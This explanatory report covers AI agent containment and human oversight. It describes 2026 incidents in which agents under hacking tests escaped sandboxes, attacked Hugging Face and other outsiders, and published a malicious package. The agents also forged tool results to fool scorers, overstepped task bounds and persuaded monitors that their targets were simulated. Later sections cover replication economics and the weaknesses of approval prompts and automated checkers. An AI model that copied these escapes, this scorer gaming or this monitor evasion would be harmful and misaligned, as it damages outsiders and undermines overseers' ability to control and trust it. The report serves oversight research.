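Small changes in earnings have large effects on the number of copies. If each copy earns $40 a day, it loses $8. A hundred copies with no savings earn $4,000, which pays for only 83 copies the next day, and those earn enough for 69 the day after. In less than four weeks, no copies are left.

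| Limit | Number it acts on | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies demand more proof of identity | Cost of starting a copy | $120 to $240 | Doubles in 14 days |
| Lawful agents compete for the same work | Daily earnings | $60 to $54 | Doubles in 14 days |
| Payment companies freeze accounts | Daily earnings | $60 to $40 | Dies out |
| Hosts find and remove copies | Share shut down each day | 0% to 10% | Stops growing |
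| A model company cancels a shared key | Number of copies running | All copies on that key stop | Starts again from whatever is left |

As long as copies earn a profit and nobody shuts them down, making them more expensive to start slows their growth but doesn't stop it. Shutdowns and lower earnings can reverse it. At the break-even shutdown rate of 10% a day, a copy lasts ten days on average, just long enough to save for a replacement. The example also favors the agents by assuming that earnings per copy stay fixed. A population of 100,000 would take in $6 million a day, or more than $2 billion a year, and few businesses of that size can hide what they are.

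An agent that runs on hacked machines pays no rent, so freezing its bank accounts matters much less, and a copy doesn't need to save money before replicating again. In experiments by Air and colleagues, each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, whereas a 2024 estimate they cite puts the median time for companies to detect a break-in at ten days. The supply of vulnerable machines and the chance that each attempt succeeds limit the growth of this kind of population.

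Crawley and Tanaka model that second kind of growth. If agents work separately, the population grows only when q > μ ÷ κ. Here q is the chance that an attempt to add copies succeeds, κ is the average number of copies a success adds per existing copy, and μ is the share of copies lost in the time an attempt takes. If a success adds two copies and defenders remove 10% in that time, each attempt must have more than a 5% chance of success. This threshold doesn't depend on the size of the population, because a hundred agents gain and lose copies at the same rate per agent as one.

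Collaboration changes this, because agents that share discoveries may succeed more often in larger groups. Suppose a group of ten succeeds 3% of the time and a group of a thousand succeeds 8% of the time. With the same 5% threshold, the small group dies out and the large one grows, even though no single agent is more capable. Crawley and Tanaka conclude that safe results from a few agents can't guarantee that larger numbers will be safe. They propose that developers increase the number of agents gradually, in controlled environments, and measure how hacking ability rises with it.

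They describe the model as a toy, and two of its assumptions favour growth: vulnerable machines never run out, and defenders remove the same share of copies however many there are. A thousand agents breaking into computers would probably attract more attention than ten, so the share removed might rise as fast as the success rate, and the threshold might never appear.

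## What happened when agents under test reached real systems?

In Crawley and Tanaka's model, agents that share discoveries can succeed where the same agents would fail alone. Something like this happened in July 2026, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, arrived at these figures after six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

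In 2026, agents from four companies got into systems that belonged to somebody else while taking tests of their hacking skills. In these tests, called capture-the-flag exercises, an agent has to break into a target computer and bring back a hidden piece of data (the flag) as proof. Developers run them to learn what a model could do if someone misused it. They switch off the safeguards that normally block hacking, because a test shows little about the ability of a model that refuses to try. Only the sandbox then keeps the agent away from real systems.

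### Two months of warnings at OpenAI

The trouble began in training on 8 May, when an agent had a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it couldn't reach. It tried to get onto the internet and failed, but left a stray file in an internal service that agents used for installing software. Four days later, another agent that was missing a file left a note in the same service, asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found notes like this and began leaving their own. They didn't have to break into anything, because OpenAI had given them all the same login.

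| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet | Around this time, an internal team saw some of the messages and the forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the software service | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Security staff rebuilt it, which wiped the messages, and tests resumed |
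| 8–10 July | Set up a new message board, got back online and found Hugging Face users' exposed credentials | OpenAI did not know |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July |
| 16 July | Were attacking OpenAI's own network | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in |
| 19 July | Took administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to investigate |
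| 20 July | Lost access as OpenAI shut the tests down | OpenAI linked its investigation to Hugging Face's |

The June alert is the most worrying entry. The tool worked, and the responders correctly traced the activity to agents that were using the service as a message board and a way through the network, but they then advised that nobody needed to stop the test. More monitoring would not have helped with that decision. In July, the leaders handling the outage didn't understand why the messages mattered, although another team had seen some of them in May. Rebuilding the service cleared the board, but agents running the main model in the attack had a new one working within days. That model had trained while the first board existed, according to OpenAI's technical report.

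On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. Three days later, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the break-in, which suggested that both companies were investigating the same attackers. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder.

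The agents' attack on OpenAI triggered the alert that finally exposed them. That attack played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to learn what they had done.

### How much damage did they do?

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. They downloaded four private code repositories and took credentials for cloud accounts and the staff messaging system. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. Inside OpenAI, agents could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's own monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. The agents hijacked an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and used it as a base for the attack.

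OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products. An attacker with the same control could have done far more damage, such as deleting data or tampering with software that other companies use. One agent noticed that it could shut down or delete Hugging Face's servers and decided against it on ethical grounds, but it kept using the stolen credentials.

The attack ended without the agents choosing to stop. Many of them stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons Wijk and colleagues couldn't establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

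### Tasks that no model had solved

OpenAI's test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up there ((0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700)).

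Some of these tasks are probably impossible. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the flaw the task specifies. That would be at least 269 tasks, more than the 198 that no model had passed, so either the estimate is too high or models had passed some tasks without using that flaw.

The link between unsolved tasks and cheating doesn't prove that the agents cheated only because their tasks were impossible. The agents had a long time to work and no good way to give up, and an agent that can't solve its task keeps working for longer, which gives it more time to find the message board. OpenAI had also allowed some agents far more reasoning than it allows in its products, and those agents were more likely to take part.

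The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. They didn't need the answers, because within hours of setting up the board they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI's version made no such check, so they could have submitted the flags and received full marks. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer. It was the main motive for about 60 of them, while about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

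For the same reason, agents tried to falsify the records of their own actions. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contain tool calls with faked results. All the fakes they found were small trials, and the agents said they were trying to deceive the scorer, not people. OpenAI writes that no such attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The fakes in the transcripts it handed over seem to contradict this, unless its monitors read a different record. The disagreement matters because monitoring depends on reliable logs.

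### Why did so many agents join in?

OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, and most never used the message board. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined it. One would expect something similar from Vaid's experiments, in which agents copied the cheating they saw teammates get away with.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. It took this as authorisation, although, as with prompt injection, the message came from a source with no right to give orders.

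A few agents refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset because it considered this social engineering. But none alerted a human, and Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered doing so. Some thought reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it.

OpenAI's training had encouraged some of this behaviour. The research model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI never intended to release, had been trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. In one training task, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the site had no setting for that. The agent took control of the underlying computer, changed the time and earned a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the model. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem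 is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents, and the training record supports that view.

The independent investigation has limits too. OpenAI could redact the findings and set the scope, which left out May's events and the attack on OpenAI itself. Wijk and colleagues had to use GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the reading. Sol was also the second model in the attack, and they can't rule out that it misled them. The counts of agents and messages are more reliable than the analysis of motives because they depend less on how a model interpreted the transcripts. Forlini (2026) adds in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report omits the exact prompt its researchers used.

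### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

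The four incidents involved seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work. All took place in exercises built by Irregular, an outside testing company. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The prompts also didn't specify which systems were off limits.

| Model | What went wrong in the exercise | What the model did | How it ended |
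|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally cut itself off from its target | Took over an outsider's machine and read one person's private information | It used up its budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It couldn't find the flag, then found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one | Downloaded user records and, in one run, deleted an account | In that run, the company's system stopped responding |
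| Claude Mythos 5 | It tried to reach its target through a public software repository | Published a malicious package and entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated company's system | It recognised a real company and stopped |

Mythos 5 made the most extensive effort. It set out to publish the package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, so that the fictional company would install it. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and it first tried to get a phone number to register one. It tried to use other people's payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the number. When this failed, it found an email provider that didn't require one. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but by then 15 real systems had installed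 and run it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that deliberately install new packages to check them. One of the systems leaked credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter its database.

The choice of victims was lucky. A package that ordinary programmers had installed could have exposed people with no protection against it.

The early Opus 4.6 realised that it had made its task impossible and tried to end the session, but the command didn't work. It tried seven more times before the session ended. When researchers replayed the internal model's run with a working way to quit, it gave up every time, within four turns of losing its target. Together with OpenAI's unsolved tasks, this suggests that an easy precaution is to let every agent report, without penalty, that a task is impossible.

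Anthropic was even slower than OpenAI to detect what had happened, discovering the January incident about seven months after it occurred. Neither of the two affected organisations it had managed to reach by 30 July had noticed anything.

### Did Claude believe it was in a simulation?

In July, Anthropic judged these incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Claude had repeatedly written that the systems it attacked were part of a simulation, and the prompt had given it reason to think so. In September the company withdrew that judgment, saying it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed. It now found two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which Claude interpreted evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and recklessness, in which it pursued the task even when this could do harm.

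The change is based largely on resampling experiments. Researchers took the record of an incident, edited what the model had seen just before a decision, and ran the model from that point many times. If Mythos 5 had attacked because it thought everything was simulated, evidence that the internet was real should have made it attack less often. When researchers added such evidence just before the model committed to the malicious package, the share of replays in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it still went ahead in roughly 45% of replays, about as often as before.

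Mythos 5 could recognise evidence that a system was real. When researchers showed each piece of evidence in isolation to separate copies of the model, the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said so about only 1%. In one replay, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When the researchers asked why it was going ahead, it lowered its estimate to 1–2% instead of stopping. Even a 5% chance of attacking strangers' computers should have been enough to make it stop, since stopping would only have meant leaving an exercise unfinished.

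Clear statements worked better than hints. A line stating that the host was live on the public internet always stopped Mythos 5 from publishing the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays the model looked for a simulated way to publish it. A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40% of the time when the model had taken three more turns since. An instruction given at the start of a 30-hour run may therefore have little effect by the end.

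Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but wrongly assumed that the organisers had arranged for the company to take part. The model acted against the company's site in about 69% of replays, and evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice on the site forbidding access cut the rate to about 23%, and the remaining actions were mostly harmless reading. A note from the operator cut the rate to zero. A written list of permitted systems might have prevented this incident, but Mythos 5 would probably have needed frequent reminders as well.

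Anthropic had taken the internal model's decision to stop, described in the July report, as a tentative sign that newer models behave better. But in replays from the same point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each further ten actions gave it another independent 5.5% chance, it would have had only a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions (1 − 0.945^10), and if its decisions were closely linked, it might never have stopped.

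Anthropic couldn't find a single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, but it now says that removing one set of training tasks was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually poor behaviour. The tasks were impossible, and the model earned a reward only by accepting failure. Anthropic trained one version with these tasks and one without. Staff found the second much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The released version had also been penalised in training for asking unnecessary questions. Meeting users' wish for an agent that interrupts them less can therefore affect how it behaves when it should stop.

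The biased reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's monitors, a Claude model that reviewed the Mythos 5 transcript afterwards. It flagged only about 1% of the actions because it accepted the argument that nothing was real. When shown the transcript without that reasoning, it flagged about 50%. OpenAI, by contrast, says that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. The two results are compatible because many of OpenAI's agents openly wrote that they were exceeding their task, while Mythos 5 excused its actions by arguing that nothing was real, which it may have believed.

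### Would newer models do the same?

Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercises, in which the only solution lay outside the permitted systems, and measured how often each model took at least one severely harmful action. These actions included breaking into an outsider's system, planting malicious software and deceiving a person. Mythos 5 took at least one such action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1.

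This is a large improvement on Mythos 5, but the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored only 21% and 22%. The results are therefore stronger evidence that Mythos 5 was unusually bad than that models are steadily improving. The absolute rates are hard to interpret because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and because the two newer models did serious harm only after saying, correctly, that their surroundings were fake.

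In a simplified copy of the Hugging Face attack, none of Anthropic's released models attacked the simulated company, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs. The researchers had made the attack technically easy, so the difference probably reflects willingness more than skill. The result also supports OpenAI's suspicion that rewarding cheating in training contributed to the real attack.

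### The UK, Meta and Google cases

From 25 to 28 July, days after OpenAI's disclosure, agents also took unauthorised actions during tests by the UK AI Security Institute. Lagonsin (2026), in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*, reports that the institute reviewed 122 runs of seven models and found 19 such actions in ten runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. According to Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, the attempts failed and the institute knows of no real-world harm.

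AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had deliberately allowed internet access, so a false statement that the internet was unavailable can't be the whole explanation for such behaviour. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes the institute as finding "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviours" and says the severity exceeded what the institute had anticipated.

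Meta has also said that one of its models hacked a real system during pre-release testing. Google confirmed a similar case in which, according to The Indian Express, Gemini hacked three companies. These cases add little detail, but they make it unlikely that the problem comes from one company's training methods or one badly built sandbox.

### What can incidents in tests prove?

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Mythos 5 published malware on a real repository, without any human telling them to. Either incident is enough to show that agents can do serious unauthorised things to outsiders while pursuing an ordinary goal such as passing a test.

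The incidents are much weaker evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use. Developers had switched off safeguards and told the agents to hack something, which few users do. Anthropic's first search found six bad runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, but that rate applies only to its own mix of exercises. Models also often suspect that they are being tested, so their behaviour in tests is a weaker guide to their behaviour elsewhere.

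OpenAI's preliminary experiments suggest that ChatGPT's normal safeguards, including its instructions and surrounding software, could reduce models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. If that reduction had applied evenly in July, about seven of the 700 attackers would have remained. They would probably have achieved far less, since the attack depended on hundreds of agents sharing their work. But a single agent started the main message board, so a low rate per agent is less reassuring when a company runs tens of thousands at once.

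There is also evidence of this behaviour outside hacking exercises. Anthropic gave its models simulated programming and data tasks that they couldn't finish without probing or breaking out of a sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to get out in about 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Impossible tasks, long runs and passwords left where an agent can find them are all common in ordinary work. Anthropic's models also got around restrictions on real websites during routine research.

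The evidence about human oversight is stronger because the people and companies involved were real. OpenAI's staff saw forbidden internet access in late May and let a suspicious test continue in June. The company learned of its agents' attack a week after the attack ended. Anthropic took months to find its incidents, and it looked for them only because another company had disclosed its own. Both companies have since tightened containment, and state attorneys general have begun asking OpenAI questions. But both were well funded and knew that the models they were testing could hack. Most businesses that run agents have less expertise and less reason to expect their own software to launch an attack.

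## Can human supervision keep up with an agent?

In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff received a correct alert and traced it to the agents under test, but advised that nobody needed to stop the test. To be useful, a supervisor has to notice a problem, know enough to recognise it, and have time to act. These demands depend on whether the supervisor approves each action before it runs, watches the agent and interrupts, or reviews the work afterwards.

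| Form of supervision | What the person must notice | What the person must know | Time to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | One dangerous request among many routine ones | What the action will do, and whether the task needs it | As long as they like, but the agent waits |
| Watching and interrupting | That the agent is going off course | What it should be doing at this point | Often seconds |
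| Reviewing afterwards | A mistake in work that looks finished | What correct work looks like, including details the agent left out | Until the effects spread or become permanent |

### What the approval rate leaves out

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's prompts, up from 93% in the company's earlier figures. Approval fatigue, the loss of attention as prompts accumulate, appeared within weeks of the product's launch.

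The approval rate alone can't show how many dangers people miss, because most prompts are harmless and deserve approval. If ten of 1,000 prompts are dangerous and users refuse 70 in total, the approval rate is 93% whichever prompts they refuse. Careful users might refuse all ten dangerous actions and 60 others they didn't want. Users who refused 70 at random would stop fewer than one of the ten on average.

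Measuring how often people miss dangerous prompts requires prompts already known to be dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers' own code was not at risk, so developers working on their own company's database would probably do better. Anthropic also used the result to justify replacing approval prompts with its own automated checker. The drop within sessions is harder to dismiss, although testers who clicked through carelessly may also have reached more prompts.

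Claude Code users refuse 3% of individual requests but reject 39% of the plans it shows them. Many of those rejections are probably about taste rather than danger, but they show that people will object when a question concerns what they want. A prompt about a single command is easier to approve without much thought. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) worried about permissions at first, then came to think, "okay, it's asking for similar permissions".

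About 62% of users have either used the mode that skips all approval prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions to the computer), and a quarter of interactive sessions start with approvals off. Without a better system, these users are likely to let the agent act with no approval at all.

### Why people defer to a machine

Even an alert person may accept a bad action because the agent proposed it. This is automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion over other evidence. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) separates errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the system didn't flag.

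In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested whether radiologists would follow wrong suggestions. Each of 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cautions that the AI was simulated and that the figures don't carry over directly to practice.

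In a newer mammography study, the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly gave no warning, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Eye tracking showed that readers also spent less time looking at those cases.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found four studies with no automation bias, all of which had experts doing tasks like their real work. Many of the studies that did find the bias used paid online workers to judge things they had no knowledge of or stake in. This is a good reason to doubt the exact 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. But the radiologists showed the bias even though they were experts reading mammograms, so expertise reduces the problem without removing it.

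The design of the review also affects how many errors people catch. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants accepted more wrong figures when rejecting one meant extra work. Bonus pay had no consistent effect, but people sceptical of AI caught more errors. An agent's approval prompt also makes refusing more work, since approving takes one keystroke and refusing usually means telling the agent what to do instead.

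### Watching and interrupting

People who use Claude Code a lot tend to stop approving each step and watch instead. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with no approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so about twice as often. More experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

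Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. That is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction. When Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions, it found that users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by cases where Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). None of the common reasons was specifically about preventing harm, although some corrections may have prevented it. The study shows that many experienced users are paying attention, but it can't establish how many dangerous actions they stop.

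People also seem to supervise agents less on harder tasks. In a separate sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's business customers and other developers, a person was involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Claude classified these calls too, and manual checks found that it sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true shares are probably lower. The data cover one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026, and nearly half the calls were for software work, which is unusually easy to test and undo.

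Supervision gets harder as the number of agents grows. A person supervising one agent that acts every 15 seconds has 15 seconds to understand each action, but only three seconds when supervising five such agents. Anthropic warns that this kind of supervision requires users who are technical and attentive enough to notice when an agent goes off course, and that it is much less likely to work with several agents at once.

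Anthropic nevertheless advises policymakers not to require human approval of every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company benefits from that advice, but the evidence on fatigue and automation bias supports it. That evidence doesn't show that watching an agent is an adequate replacement for approving each action.

### Reviewing afterwards

A reviewer can work more slowly than the agent, but the work they receive usually looks finished. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people short programming tasks and a coding agent that sometimes delivered a silent defect, meaning an error that passed the supplied checks. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects. When they missed one, they rated their confidence at four or five out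 of five in 79% of cases.

Participants made at least one extra check in 65 of the 71 cases, but checks aimed at the task's requirements produced evidence that could expose the defect in only 35. For example, rerunning only the sample transaction wouldn't reveal that a program handled refunds wrongly. In five of those 35 cases, the participant didn't realise what the evidence meant. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

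The tasks were low-stakes exercises, so professionals might take more care with their own code. But a professional reviewing hours of an agent's work has far more to read, and may start with the agent's summary. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents on tasks in which a page they had to open contained a fact that made the requested action harmful. Across three set-ups, agents carried out the action and told the user nothing in 77%, 50% and 15% of runs. In each set-up, they carried it out and told the user in less than 2% of runs. A reviewer who relied on the agents' reports would have missed nearly all the harm.

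Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, describe a reduced-supervision paradox in which an agent is valuable because its user can stop watching, but somebody still has to verify the work. That job moves to the software around the agent, which sets permissions, keeps logs, pauses risky actions and undoes mistakes. If the software mainly keeps logs, the user has to check the work later, perhaps after the agent has bought a non-refundable ticket, when even a complete log can't recover the money.

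Shi and DiFranzo examined 46 research papers and 17 other documents about agents to see which of these functions developers and researchers describe publicly. Forty of the 63 clearly described the agent's tools, and 37 clearly described its logs or other monitoring. Only six clearly explained where a check would pause the agent before a consequential action, four described a checker that was independent of the agent, two explained how to recover from a harmful action, and one described a way for affected people to challenge what had happened.

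These counts are weak evidence about the agents. Shi and DiFranzo chose the documents for their technical detail, one person did the main coding, and a research paper may have no reason to describe a complaints process. Companies may also have controls they don't publish. The argument doesn't depend on the counts, though, because a log can help someone repair a mistake but can't make an irreversible action reversible.

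### Letting another model check

An automated checker doesn't get tired, and it can judge an action before it runs. Claude Code's auto mode lets an agent read files and edit the current project freely, then sends most other actions to a second model. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this model first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement, and reasons at length only about actions that the first step flags. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might bias it towards approval.

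In Anthropic's original test, auto mode caught about 83% of "overeager" actions, in which an agent trying to help goes beyond what its user authorised. It missed about nine of the 52 such actions (17%), and with so small a sample, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as having the user's consent. For instance, a request to tidy up a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the change's history.

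The checker's 17% miss rate applies only to overeager actions. If an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and oversteps once in every 1,000, the checker would miss an overeager action about once every three days (2 × 0.17 = 0.34 a day). If misses are independent, the chance that at least one overeager action gets through is 53% after four attempts and 84% after ten (1 − 0.83^10). The checker also wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions, or about eight a day for this agent, though the agent can usually find another way to continue.

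Auto mode did better on the dangerous commands that Anthropic showed to its testers, blocking 89% of them. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with auto mode. People choose which mode to use, so the two groups of sessions may have involved different tasks. Still, both results suggest that auto mode is safer than a typical user clicking through prompts.

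An independent test was much less favourable. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, found that the checkers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. In one task, a user asked an agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The agent was allowed to delete only the user's own files, but the user didn't mention this in the request, and the checker let the agent delete a colleague's.

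Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. A checker can hardly enforce a rule it hasn't been given, and switching to a stronger model didn't reliably help. Claude Code missed fewer out-of-scope actions with Claude Opus 5.5, but only because the model refused to give a verdict, which Claude Code treats as a block. Claude Code also blocked far more legitimate work with this model.

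Stating the permitted scope in the request cut the miss rates to between 8% and 26%. When Yang and colleagues reran the tasks with the scope stated, the agents proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. These results are a best case, because the added statements contained the same rules the test used for marking. But they do show that users can contribute something a better checker can't, since users often know which files, people and accounts the task is supposed to involve.

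A second model that learned the same habits in training may share the agent's mistakes, much as the Claude monitor accepted Mythos 5's claims that nothing was real. Two checkers that each miss 17% of overeager actions would together miss about 3% if their errors were independent, but 17% if they missed the same ones. Shi and DiFranzo add that even a different model isn't independent if it relies on the same incomplete record.

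Human approval would have added little to auto mode in Anthropic's experiment. Testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode would have allowed, so having a person approve every prompt as well would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. People might do better if they saw far fewer prompts, and only the kind they can judge.

### From 200 prompts to five

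An action deserves a person's attention if it is hard to undo, affects someone who didn't agree to it, costs a lot or is new for this agent. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists payments, deletions, credentials, permission changes and outside messages as each needing a defined form of oversight. New kinds of action deserve attention because a user's approval of one kind is poor evidence that they would approve another.

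Here is how these tests might apply to an agent that plans a conference and would otherwise produce 200 prompts in a day. The numbers are invented.

| Requests | Number | Why they need more or less attention | Who decides | Prompts left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read approved public websites | 118 | Nothing changes | A fixed rule allows them | 0 |
| Edit drafts in the project folder | 50 | The user can restore earlier versions | A fixed rule allows them, and the user reviews the result | 0 |
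| Make small changes to the user's calendar and accounts | 16 | Easy to undo, but one uses an unfamiliar tool | An automated checker, which refers the unfamiliar one to the user | 1 |
| Email enquiries to venues | 13 | Permanent and sent to outsiders, but nearly identical | The user approves the text and all 13 recipients together | 1 |
| Pay a deposit, sign a contract and send the guest list to a caterer | 3 | Costly, binding or a risk to other people's privacy | The user approves each one | 3 |

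The first two rows remove 168 of the 200 prompts, or 84%, the same reduction Anthropic achieved by letting Claude Code work freely inside a sandbox. The checker and the grouped approval remove another 27, leaving five. At 20 seconds each, all 200 prompts would take the user 67 minutes. The user could instead spend three minutes on each of the remaining five, which would take 15 minutes in total and give each prompt nine times as much attention.

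Reducing the number of prompts won't be enough if the remaining ones are hard to understand. Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in their sessions. A useful prompt would read, "Pay a £2,400 deposit to this venue for 12 March; it can't be refunded," and show the contract. It must also appear before the agent pays. The person answering needs to know the budget and have the authority to refuse.

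Automated checks can also help direct attention. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors assessed cases with advice from ChatGPT, which contained deliberate, serious errors in half the cases. Some doctors also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each piece of advice, based on three models from different families. They reasoned significantly better than doctors who saw only the advice.

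Sorting actions one by one still misses harmful combinations, such as copying the guest list into a draft and then attaching that draft to the venue enquiries. The user would have to check the attachment as well as the text to catch this, or a monitor would have to follow the whole sequence of actions, as OpenAI's now does. Anthropic still recommends that users themselves review Claude's actions for high-stakes changes to live systems.

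Agents also need a rule for what to do when nobody answers. An agent working overnight can hold a payment until morning and keep comparing venues, but it shouldn't treat silence as permission. In auto mode, Claude Code asks the user what to do after the checker has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. If it has no way to ask a person, it shuts down.

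## Which technical limits work, and where do they fail?

Approval prompts and automated checkers rely on a judgment about what an agent is about to do, and that judgment is sometimes wrong. A technical limit removes the agent's ability to take the action, so it can hold even if the model, the user and the checker are all wrong. Anthropic describes this as a choice between supervising what an agent does and what it is able to do.

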